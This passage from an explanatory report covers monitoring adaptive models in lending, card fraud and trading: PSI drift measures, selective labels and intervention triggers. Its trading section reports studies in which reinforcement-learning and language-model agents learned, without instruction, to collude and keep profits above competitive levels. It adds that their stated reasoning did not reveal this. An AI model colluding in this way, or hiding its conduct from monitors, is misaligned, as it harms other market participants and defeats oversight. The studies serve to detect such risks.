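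All of these methods work poorly when staff override the model for reasons that the data don't record. For example, if staff refuse people with court judgments for debt, and the data don't include the judgments, approved and declined applicants with identical records are not really alike.

### Paying for the missing evidence

The lender could instead approve a small random sample of the people it would normally decline. Approving 5% of self-employed applicants adds 50 loans a year. If the group is as risky as it looks, the lender expects to lose £6,000. At the true default rate of 6%, three of the 50 default in the first year. That brings the total to 7 defaults in 70 loans, or 10%, so the lender still declines the group. After the second year the total is 10 in 120, or 8.3%, and the lender starts to approve the group.

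Lending to one declined group to test its score can be cheap, but a lender that declines a hundred small groups would have to pay for the test in all of them, and most of their low scores are probably accurate. A calculation of the lender's profit also leaves out the harm that a default can do to the borrower.

Lenders can reduce the cost of testing by limiting whom they test or how much they lend. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates a lender that samples only applicants whose predicted risk is too uncertain to place them clearly on one side of the threshold, and stops when its budget runs out. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests starting with very small loans or low-limit cards. The lender loses less when a borrower defaults, but also learns less, since someone may repay a small loan on time and still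 default on a large one.

In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomizing 8% of decisions lowered the existing policy's expected score by about 0.5%, or $1.41 to $1.66 per decision. The experiment did not measure the effect on cash collected.

Insurers have the same problem with fraud, because they know for certain whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated ways of choosing which claims to investigate in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. An insurer that always investigated the claims rated most likely to be fraudulent could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it handled. They propose choosing claims at random instead, with each claim's chance of being investigated proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. The insurer would then be 20 times as likely to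 investigate a claim rated at 20% as one rated at 1%, but it would still investigate a few of the low-rated ones. In the simulations, an insurer using this strategy did learn the true pattern.

The problem is harder for the card issuer because no customer disputes a payment that never went through, so the issuer has to decide how to label the payments it blocks. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 it blocks each day are frauds. If it leaves all the blocked payments out of the training data, later versions of the model won't learn from the frauds that the current one catches best, and may stop blocking them. If it labels them all as fraud, it adds 8,000 honest payments a day to the examples of fraud, and later versions will block more payments like those. Either choice could keep moving the model in one direction, so that small nightly changes add up to a large one.

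The issuer can avoid both errors by asking customers whether a blocked payment was theirs, though not everyone will answer. It could also let through a random 1% of the payments it would have blocked, or 100 a day. The 20 frauds among them, at £200 each, would cost £4,000 a day.

### When repeated refitting settles down

Selective labels change which outcomes a firm sees. A model can also change the outcomes themselves, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when a firm keeps refitting a model to data that the previous version influenced. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters of the model now in use, the next ones are

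$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here $D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that arises while the current model is in use, $z$ is one case with its outcome, and $\ell$ is a model's error on that case. The firm picks the parameters that would have given the smallest average error on the data the current model helped to produce. The process has settled when refitting returns the same model.

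Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably smooth error functions, this happens whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. The curvature $\gamma$ describes how sharply the average error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so a large $\gamma$ means that the data determine those values precisely. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the error, which the fitting procedure uses to adjust the parameters, can change when the data or the parameters change. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so refitting converges if people react weakly enough to changes in the model to keep this ratio below 1.

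Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate $\theta$ for a group of borrowers and charges them more interest when the prediction is higher. The extra interest makes some of them default, so the actual default rate is $4\% + \varepsilon\theta$. If the lender measures error as $\frac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$, then $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 1, and the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a first prediction of 4%, the lender observes 6%, predicts 6%, then observes 7%, and its predictions approach 8%. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the predictions go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and keep rising.

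A model can be stable without being good. Once the lender reaches 8%, its predictions are exactly right and pass any accuracy test, but half of the defaults happen only because of the interest those predictions led it to charge.

Financial firms often can't rely on the proof. The error of a gradient-boosting model is not a smooth function of its parameters. People may also react abruptly. If thieves all abandon a method as soon as the issuer starts to block it, a tiny change in the model causes a large shift in the data, and $\varepsilon$ is huge. The proof also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, but in a market the data also depend on rivals' models and on what everyone has learned so far. Refitting may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples in which refitting never settles.

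### Thieves who learn what the issuer blocks

A thief who tries a stolen card learns something about the issuer's fraud checks from whether the payment goes through. If the issuer blocked online payments based only on their amount, with a cut-off between £0 and £1,000, the thief could try £500, then £250 or £750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten attempts would locate the cut-off to within about £1. Real fraud models use many inputs, which makes the search much harder, and the issuer may cancel the card after a few declined payments. But a gang with thousands of card numbers can keep testing after some are cancelled.

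Retraining every night adds little protection over retraining weekly, because thieves learn within seconds whether a method works, while the issuer has to wait for disputes. If disputes take 30 days and the issuer retrains weekly, a new method can work for up to 37 days before a retrained model has any confirmed examples of it. Nightly retraining reduces that to 31 days.

Retraining can also let old fraud methods return. Suppose thieves switch from electronics to grocery vouchers when the issuer starts blocking electronics purchases. After 90 days, the issuer's training window contains almost no electronics fraud, so the model may start to let it through. Thieves who occasionally retry the old method will notice and return to it. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, with the model always well fitted to the previous quarter's fraud. Keeping old fraud examples in the training data should help,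 as should fixed rules that still apply when the model no longer detects an old method.

Tests on historical payments cannot measure how thieves adapt to a new fraud model. The thieves behind the frauds in a public dataset such as IEEE-CIS were reacting to the controls in place at the time, and the recorded frauds stay the same when a researcher tests a new model. A model that does well on old data may therefore do worse in use, and its advantage may shrink as thieves learn about it.

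### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Trading models can also adapt to each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated market learned to limit competition, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate.

The market has two informed traders, who know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. Noise traders place random orders, and a group of outside investors buys less as the price rises. A market maker sees only the combined total of the informed and noise traders' orders, and sets the price to limit its pricing errors and the cost of holding stock. An informed trader who orders $x$ units of an asset worth $v$ at price $p$ earns $(v-p)x$. A bigger order moves the price against both informed traders, so they would earn the most if both traded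 moderately, but each is tempted to trade more.

Each trader uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values $Q(s,x)$ for placing order $x$ in situation $s$. The situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. After each trade the algorithm updates one entry:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the profit just earned, $\pi$, plus the estimated value of the best order in the next situation $s'$, discounted by $\rho$. This term gets a weight of $\alpha = 0.01$. At first the algorithm often picks orders at random, but it does so less and less until it always picks the order with the highest estimated value.

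Dou and colleagues measured the result with an index,

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi^C - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\pi^C$ is the traders' actual average profit, $\pi^N$ the profit under ordinary competition, and $\pi^M$ what a perfect cartel would earn. With little noise, $\Delta$ was about 0.75. This sounds dramatic, but it corresponds to profits only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel gains little in this market. Other investors lose in further ways, since prices reflect the asset's value less well and orders move them more.

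The traders reached this outcome in two ways. With little noise and many outside investors, they learned to punish aggressive trading, which the last price then reveals fairly well. When the researchers forced one trader to trade aggressively for a single period, it earned more in that period, but both traders became aggressive in the next and were worse off. They did not react to price changes below a certain size. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, $\Delta$ fell to zero.

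When there was a lot of noise or there were few outside investors, the trading algorithms held back because of a learning error. An aggressive order sometimes loses a lot through bad luck. The algorithm then gives that order a low value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the order does well through good luck, the algorithm keeps using it, and further results correct the estimate. The lender that declined the self-employed made the same mistake. Both algorithms earn more because both become too cautious, and neither reacts when the other is forced to trade aggressively. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity".

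### How realistic is the collusion?

Some of the dispute is about the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, as higher profits from restrained trading, where a trader could earn still more for one period by abandoning the restraint. But Brown's objection has some force for the second route, where no trader is enforcing restraint on the others. The difference between the routes also affects the remedy. A firm can fix a learning error by changing the algorithm, but traders that punish each other are already doing what is profitable.

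A more serious difficulty is that the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second for 6.5 hours a day, that would take between about three years and more than 8,000 years, and no real market would stay the same for so long. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them. This would save time, but what the algorithms learned would carry over to real markets only if the simulated rivals behaved like the real ones.

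Newer algorithms weaken the objection. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that they could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, roughly two trading days at the same pace. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. However, the two simulated firms sold products with predictable demand, so they didn't have to detect a rival's behaviour through the noise of a financial market.

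Real trading firms also differ from each other. In the March 2025 version of the paper by Dou and colleagues, all the traders run the same algorithm with the same settings. The researchers consider this helpful to collusion but not necessary. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much similarity matters, using language-model agents that set product prices. Two identical, patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival. With five agents, it was 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

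The closest thing to a replication supports the learning-error explanation more than the punishment explanation. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade aggressively for a period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, yet the rival never reacted, and trading aggressively was profitable. Traders that considered only the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less aggressively. With less noise the rival reacted a little, but trading aggressively was still profitable.

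This suggests that the punishment route depends on fairly special conditions. It doesn't refute the route, because the basic market in Tran and Yu's experiments lacks the outside investors that Dou and colleagues' theory requires for it. Tran and Yu also found that the restraint disappeared when the algorithm used counterfactual updates, which revise the values of orders it did not place as well as those it did.

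In Tran and Yu's trading experiments, language models did not punish each other unless told to. Models that were only prompted, not trained further, earned no more than competitive profits. One small model that trained by trading against copies of itself earned as much as a cartel would in one version of the market. But it had only learned a fixed rule for the size of its orders, and it traded the same way with no rival present. Tran and Yu warn against concluding that deployed trading systems are safe, because their experimental market was simple and they tested only some of the leading models.

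Market makers may have a similar problem. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers, trained by reinforcement learning, settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. Evidence from real markets is scarce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, reports that few studies have observed such agents trading together in a live market.

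Learned collusion is a plausible risk but has not yet been demonstrated. A firm would find it hard to notice, since a model that had learned to trade less aggressively would show steady profits and modest orders. A model's stated reasoning is not a reliable check either. In one experiment described in the survey, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

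### When many firms' models react alike

Models can also cause harm together without any restraint or punishment, simply by responding to the same data in the same way. Suppose several firms forecast how far a piece of news will move a share price, and trade on the forecast. Their trades push the price in the predicted direction. If the news alone would move the price by $a$, and $N$ firms all forecast a move of $\theta$, the actual move is

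$$a + N\varepsilon\theta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the effect of one firm's trades. The firms then refit their models to what happened. Take $\varepsilon = 0.15$. A single firm would settle on a forecast of $a/(1-0.15)$, which is 18% too high as a measure of the news but correct as a forecast of the price. With five firms, $N\varepsilon = 0.75$ and the price moves four times as far as the news justifies. With eight, $N\varepsilon = 1.2$, and the forecasts grow without settling at all.

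In the five-firm case, every firm's forecasts are accurate and its trades have the same modest effect as before. A monitor could not tell from one firm's records that the price is moving too far, or that three more firms with similar models would make the market unstable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also makes the general point that no single firm's records can show whether agents are herding, colluding or failing together. An exchange or a supervisor that sees many firms' orders has a better chance of detecting these problems.

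It is uncertain how similar firms' models are. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of how markets are designed, describes participants as "more correlated" than before. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that trading systems often rely on similar foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that many firms adapt. Firms that buy the same data or the same vendor's software could end up with similar models without intending to.

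Similar models can do harm in lending too. Suppose five lenders each wrongly decline 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five decline only one good applicant in 100,000, and an applicant wrongly declined by one lender can borrow from another and build a repayment record. If the lenders use the same model, they all decline the same 10%. No lender then collects the repayment data that would correct the mistake, even though each lender's error rate is still 10%.

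## Measuring departures from expected behaviour

A firm can get some evidence about a model's behaviour within seconds of receiving a case, but it may wait a year to learn whether the model's predictions were right. Most monitoring therefore relies on early signals, which can show that something has changed but usually not whether the change is harmful.

### Signals in the order they arrive

Data quality comes first, because software can check a case's data before the model scores it. Typical checks count missing values, look for impossible ones, such as a customer aged 200, and confirm that the latest batch of data has arrived. These simple checks address a very common fault. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups, four of them in banking or financial technology, with 37 practitioners in total.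 Data faults were the main kind of failure overall, and six of the seven groups reported them. One e-commerce team discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Checking each record would not have revealed this, because the remaining records were complete, but counting the records might have.

Data drift, a change in the mix of inputs, is visible just as early but harder to interpret, because different causes can trigger the same alarm. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 94 studies of monitoring in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of a website where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the figures, the firm should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format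 has corrupted the records, someone has to repair them.

Six of the seven focus groups tracked model scores, more than any other signal. Scores filter out some harmless drift, since a change in an input that the model barely uses hardly affects them. They also respond to faults anywhere upstream, so they are useful for detecting problems in general but not for finding the cause. One team expected about 5% of its cases to be positive, so it would treat a jump to 20% as a sign of a problem with either the population or the model. But scores can stay much the same while the model gets worse, for example when thieves switch to grocery vouchers.

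Decisions can change even when a model's scores do not, because rules turn scores into decisions. If someone at the card issuer lowers the cut-off by mistake, the blocking rate rises while the scores stay the same. Only four groups tracked decisions, though one banking practitioner in the focus groups estimated that their bank had about 100 times as many rules as models.

Human overrides can be measured once staff have reviewed some cases. Suppose the issuer's analysts review 500 blocked payments a day and normally release 200 of them. If they start releasing 300, the model may be blocking more honest customers, although new staff or pressure to clear a backlog could have the same effect. Analysts who see only blocked payments can't report the frauds that the model let through. A low override rate is also weak evidence that the model is right, because staff may be accepting its decisions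 without checking them. Leest and colleagues' catalogue of signals from the focus groups has no separate entry for overrides, though several teams relied on complaints from other staff, and one participant described colleagues as "our monitoring tool".

### Waiting for outcomes

Only outcomes show whether the predictions were right. Card disputes take weeks, and a lender that defines a bad loan as one that defaults within twelve months can't finish labelling January's loans until the following January. To judge a new model on three months of loans, it has to wait 15 months from launch.

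Incomplete outcomes also make the newest model look better than it is. Suppose the issuer's model blocks 2,000 frauds in a day and misses 500, so it catches 80%. Staff confirm the blocked frauds by phone within a day, but after a week customers have disputed only 200 of the missed ones. The model then appears to catch 2,000 out of 2,200, or 91%, and the figure falls to 80% as the other disputes arrive. Comparing this week's model with last month's on all available outcomes would therefore show a false improvement. A fairer comparison counts, for both models, only the disputes that arrived within seven days of each payment.

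Nightly retraining makes this delay a bigger problem. If disputes take 30 days, 30 newer versions will have followed by the time the issuer can measure how well one version worked. The issuer can test tonight's version on older payments, whose outcomes are known, but only if it has kept some of them out of the training data, and the test still only measures how well the model handles last month's fraud.

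Until the outcome is known, firms use proxies, which are early measurements that stand in for it. A lender might count borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that changes in inputs and predictions often serve as proxies for accuracy. Firms need to check a proxy against the real outcomes when they arrive. The relation between the two can change, as it did during the pandemic, when payment holidays hid arrears.

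If a model's own decisions prevent an outcome, a team can't observe that outcome by waiting longer. A financial technology team in the focus groups dealt with this by scoring a portion of its traffic without acting on the scores. A bank and an industrial technology firm wanted to do something similar, but regulation or business risk stopped them.

### The population stability index

Banks need a number for how far a set of scores or inputs has moved. The one they use most is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into bands, such as ranges of credit score, and compares each band's current share $a_i$ with its expected share $e_i$, usually taken from the data used to build the model:

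$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose a lender expected 50% of applicants to be low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, but the current shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Band | Expected | Current | $a-e$ | $\ln(a/e)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
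| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

No term can be negative, because $a-e$ and $\ln(a/e)$ always have the same sign. A change of ten percentage points adds more to the sum in a small band than in a large one.

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a PSI from 0.10 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a PSI above 0.25 suggests that the model may need rebuilding. The lender's PSI of 0.063 therefore counts as stable, even though the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

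Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and cut-offs of the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 example by Lewis. The formula is older. Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i a_i \ln(a_i/e_i)$, measures how far one distribution is from another, and the PSI adds the divergences in both directions, a sum that Jeffreys had introduced by 1948. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

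The population stability index (PSI) depends on how the analyst divides customers into bands. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example in which ten bands that should each hold 10% of customers instead hold 5% and 15% alternately. The PSI is 0.275, high enough to suggest rebuilding the scorecard. If the analyst merges neighbouring bands in pairs, each of the five new bands holds the expected 20% and the PSI is zero. Very fine bands cause a different problem, because the index becomes infinite when a category appears in one population but not in the other (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023).

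For the card issuer, the main weakness is that the PSI gives little weight to rare events. Suppose the issuer uses two bands, blocked and allowed. When the blocking rate rises from 1.0% to 1.9%, the PSI is

$$0.009 \ln\frac{1.9}{1.0} - 0.009 \ln\frac{98.1}{99.0} \approx 0.006$$

The model is blocking almost twice as many payments, but the population stability index (PSI) is far below 0.10. If the blocking rate rose by 0.01 percentage points every night, it would reach 4.7% after a year, and the PSI would still be only 0.06. Using more score bands would raise the PSI if other scores had also moved, but the blocking rate is a better measure for a decision that affects 1% of cases.

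### Why sample size matters

When the shares have changed only slightly, $\ln(a_i/e_i)$ is close to $(a_i-e_i)/e_i$, so the PSI is close to

$$\sum_i \frac{(a_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

This is the basis of the standard chi-squared test for comparing proportions. If both sets of shares come from random samples of the same population, with $n$ and $m$ cases and $B$ bands, the index approximately follows

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

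where $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is the chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, whose average is $B-1$.

With ten bands and 100 cases in each sample, the population stability index (PSI) averages $9 \times (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18$ when the underlying distribution has not changed. By chance, it exceeds $16.92 \times 0.02 = 0.34$ in 5% of comparisons, 0.25 in about 19%, and 0.10 in about 83%. A lender that compares quarterly batches of corporate loans this small, and investigates whenever the PSI exceeds 0.10, should therefore expect to investigate in most quarters even if nothing has changed.

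The false-alarm rate is much lower if the expected shares are known exactly, because only one sample then contributes noise. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated this, again with 100 cases and ten bands, the PSI reached 0.25 only 0.86% of the time. The small-sample problem is therefore worse when a firm compares one recent period with another than when it compares a recent period with a large development dataset.

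In large samples, the customary cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI) rarely cause false alarms, but they can miss substantial changes. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated samples of between 1,000 and a million customers from an unchanged population. In a million runs at each size, the PSI never reached 0.10, the lower customary cut-off. But if customers are divided equally into ten bands, and one band's share then falls from 10% to 5% while another's rises to 15%, the PSI is only 0.055, whatever the sample size. With 100,000 customers, chance would almost never produce a shift that large.

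A statistical test would detect it, but also shifts too small to matter. If the issuer compares a million payments today with a million from the reference period, any PSI above 0.000034 is significant at the 5% level. Moving one band from 10% to 10.13% and another from 10% to 9.87% is enough to exceed that. Card spending differs by more than this between a Friday and a Saturday, so the test would find a significant change almost every day.

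Potgieter and colleagues improve on this by testing whether any band has moved by more than the firm is willing to tolerate. They use the chi-squared sum above, with warning levels that depend on the tolerance and the sample size. However, their recommended tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 cases in 20 bands, warnings start at shifts equivalent to about 15 cases per band, or 0.15 percentage points. A firm with millions of cases would do better to choose a tolerance in percentage points, based on how much a shift would affect losses or customers.

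### Measuring the size and kind of error

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of scores without sorting them into bands. For every score $s$, it takes the share of cases at or below $s$ in each set, and reports the largest gap:

$$D = \max_s \left|F_a(s) - F_e(s)\right|$$

In the lender's example, the current share of low-risk applicants is 40% instead of 50%, and the share at low or medium risk is 70% instead of 80%, so $D$ is 10 percentage points. The test works best when scores move in a consistent direction. In du Pisanie and Visagie's example of alternating bands, the gains and losses keep cancelling out, so $D$ computed from the bands is only 5 points. Large samples also make trivial gaps statistically significant in this test. With a million cases on each side, the 5% threshold is about 0.19 points. The usual thresholds assume that scores vary continuously. Potgieter and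 colleagues note that for banded scores, the correct threshold depends on the expected share in each band.

Neither the PSI nor this test uses outcomes. If a recession makes every borrower riskier without changing who applies, the share of applicants in each band stays the same while more of them default. Du Pisanie and Visagie say the PSI is not meant to detect this case and suggest that firms use other measures for it.

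Once outcomes are available, a firm can measure ranking and calibration separately. AUC measures ranking, which is whether riskier cases receive higher scores. Calibration is whether the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a recession doubles each borrower's chance of default, borrowers stay in the same order and AUC may hardly change, but a loan with a predicted 2% chance of default now has a 4% chance. A lender that sets interest rates from those predictions will charge too little. A model can also be well calibrated overall but useless for choosing between applicants, as when it gives everyone the average default rate.

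To check calibration, an analyst compares predicted and actual defaults within each score band. Take 1,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 2%. The lender expects 20 defaults, and if loans default independently, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4$$

If loans defaulted independently, thirty-five defaults would be very unlikely to result from chance. But loans don't default independently when a large local employer closes, so the real range of defaults to expect is wider.

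An average can also hide a serious change in one group of customers. Suppose new customers make 4% of the issuer's payments, or 40,000 a day, and the model starts to block 2% of them instead of 1%. That adds 400 blocked payments a day, but the overall blocking rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.04%. Even a test that compared each night's model with the original would miss the change if it allowed a difference of 0.05 percentage points.

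Checking every group separately produces more false alarms. If the issuer tests 40 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms each time. Figures for small groups also vary more by chance. In a group that averages five blocked payments a day, ten or more will occur by chance about one day in 30. Four of the seven focus groups nevertheless broke their figures down by customer group, which can help to find a cause. One team saw errors increase in every group at once, though of different kinds. This pointed to an internal fault, which the team traced to an outage in a system that the model depended on.

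### Fixed and rolling reference windows

All of these measures need a reference window, the past period that supplies the expected values. A fixed window keeps the same period, such as the months before approval. A rolling window moves forward over time, so each month's data might be compared with the previous month's.

Rolling windows hide slow change. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into ten equal bands, and the riskiest band then grows by one percentage point a month while the others shrink. The PSI measured against the previous month never rises much above 0.001, but measured against the original shares it passes 0.10 after twelve months, when 22% of applicants are in the riskiest band. In the Bank of England slides, the PRA recommends tracking the cumulative effect of changes that are too small to matter individually. This requires a fixed reference.

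A fixed window, however, eventually flags legitimate changes. If the issuer's customers permanently move more of their shopping online, their payments will look different from those in the approval period every day from then on, so the alarm will stay on and can't warn of anything new. A reference window in June will also make every December look abnormal. Comparing each December with the previous one removes the seasonal effect but also hides any change that was already present a year ago.

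Using both a recent window and a fixed window from the approval period gives more information than using either alone, because the first helps reveal sudden faults and the second gradual shifts. When staff accept a lasting change as legitimate, they can move the fixed window and record why. The window is no longer fixed if software moves it automatically after each retraining.

An adaptive model also needs a fixed model to compare it with. Suppose the issuer's live model blocks 2.5% of today's payments, up from 1.0% at approval, and the approved version would have blocked 1.6% of the same payments. The total rise of 1.5 points then splits into two parts:

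$$\underbrace{(1.6 - 1.0)}_{\text{change in payments}} + \underbrace{(2.5 - 1.6)}_{\text{change in the model}} = 0.6 + 0.9$$

The first part is data drift and the second is model drift. A PSI computed from the live model's scores would combine them. The comparison is easy to make because it doesn't require outcomes, but the issuer has to keep the approved version running and supply it with the same inputs. The comparison also doesn't show which version is right. The live model may be blocking more payments because it has learned to detect a new kind of fraud.

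### Explanations as a monitoring tool

Some firms also monitor which inputs drive a model's predictions. In principle, this could reveal that a credit model has started to rely on something it shouldn't, even if its scores look normal. But the PRA warned in its slides that the common methods for explaining models are likely to mislead people about how important each input is.

The evidence comes from two members of the Bank of England's staff, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*. They generated artificial data with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The weights gave them a true ranking of importance. They then trained four kinds of model, including gradient boosting and a neural network, and applied four explanation methods:

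- SHAP averages how much an input changes the prediction when it joins different combinations of the other inputs.
- LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around a single case.
- Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one input varies.
- Permutation importance shuffles an input's values between cases and measures how much accuracy falls.

The experiment was repeated 500 times to measure how well each method's ranking of the inputs agreed with the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the inputs were independent, agreement was close to 1. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. The correlations were mild, with a median absolute value of about 0.20. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs fell far down the ranking or out of the top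 ten. In the example in the Bank of England slides, an input whose true rank is 46th out of 50 appears in several of the top tens.

If a model can infer loan size from monthly repayment, shuffling the loan sizes does little to worsen its predictions, so loan size looks unimportant. Shuffling also creates impossible cases, such as a £200,000 loan with repayments of £50 a month, and the model's scores for these cases reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

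The experiment doesn't fully distinguish inaccurate explanations from models that rely on unexpected variables. Cickovic and Serafino compared each ranking with the weights used to generate the data, rather than with what the trained model used. If a model relied on monthly repayment as a substitute for loan size, an accurate explanation of that model would still score badly. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using these methods to learn what causes defaults than against using them to monitor a model.

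If a model retrains every night, correlated inputs can cause false alarms in a monitor that tracks how inputs rank by importance, even when every explanation is accurate. Tonight's version may rely mostly on loan size and tomorrow's on monthly repayment, so the ranking changes while the scores stay nearly the same.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest explaining groups of related inputs together, or testing how the output responds to structured changes in the inputs. The second idea suits the card issuer. The issuer could keep a fixed set of invented payments, score them with each night's model, and check, for example, how much the score rises when the amount goes from £50 to £500 and nothing else changes. This measures behaviour directly, but only for the cases someone thought to include.

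### What firms find difficult

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on monitoring models in live use, including research papers and the websites of monitoring tools. It counts how many sources reported each problem and how many offered at least a partial solution.

| Problem | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing part of it |
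|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Trade-offs, such as coverage against cost | 19 | 9 |
| Poor alerts and badly set thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Late or missing outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

Tracing a fault to its cause was the most frequently reported problem, raised by 31 sources, but only a few sources addressed it. The data feed, the model, the rules applied after it and the servers may each belong to a different team. Focus-group participants described the same difficulty, and one spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the source data.

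Firms can rely on the solutions less than the second column suggests. Tool websites make up 39 of the 94 sources, and vendors naturally describe the problems their products address. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. Eighteen sources address drift, but separating it from seasonal variation and noise remains an open problem. Only two of the 94 monitored concept drift, the kind most likely to make predictions wrong.

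The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues also found that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face, and that accuracy and drift receive much more attention than aspects of responsible use such as fairness. The two reviews share most of their authors, so they are not fully independent.

Retraining itself disturbs the measurements. The 2026 review lists this as another unsolved problem, and it matters especially for adaptive models. A new version can distribute its scores differently, which sets off a drift alarm even though customers have not changed. A score of 0.8 may also correspond to a different fraud rate than it did under the previous version, so the old cut-off no longer has the same effect. A proxy that tracked accuracy well for one version may not do so for the next.

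Retraining can also hide whether an alarm was right. If the issuer retrains whenever its drift measure is high, and the model performs well afterwards, either the retraining fixed a problem or there was no problem to fix. The issuer can find out which by continuing to score payments with the replaced version as well.

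## Setting the conditions that call a person in

A firm can measure drift every day without anyone acting on the results, because people can't tell from a figure such as a PSI of 0.12 alone what they should do. An intervention trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a named person or an automatic control to act. Setting it in advance also means that people decide what to tolerate before they see a bad result and are tempted to excuse it.

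### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has seven parts. The card issuer's analysts review 500 blocked payments a day and normally release 200 of them, so the issuer might write this one:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of reviewed payments that analysts release |
| Reference window | The three months before approval, when the share averaged 40% |
| Threshold | 46% |
| Persistence rule | Three working days in a row |
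| Named owner | The manager of the fraud model, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | Noon on the next working day |
| Required action | Re-examine 100 released payments and decide in writing whether to suspend nightly updates |

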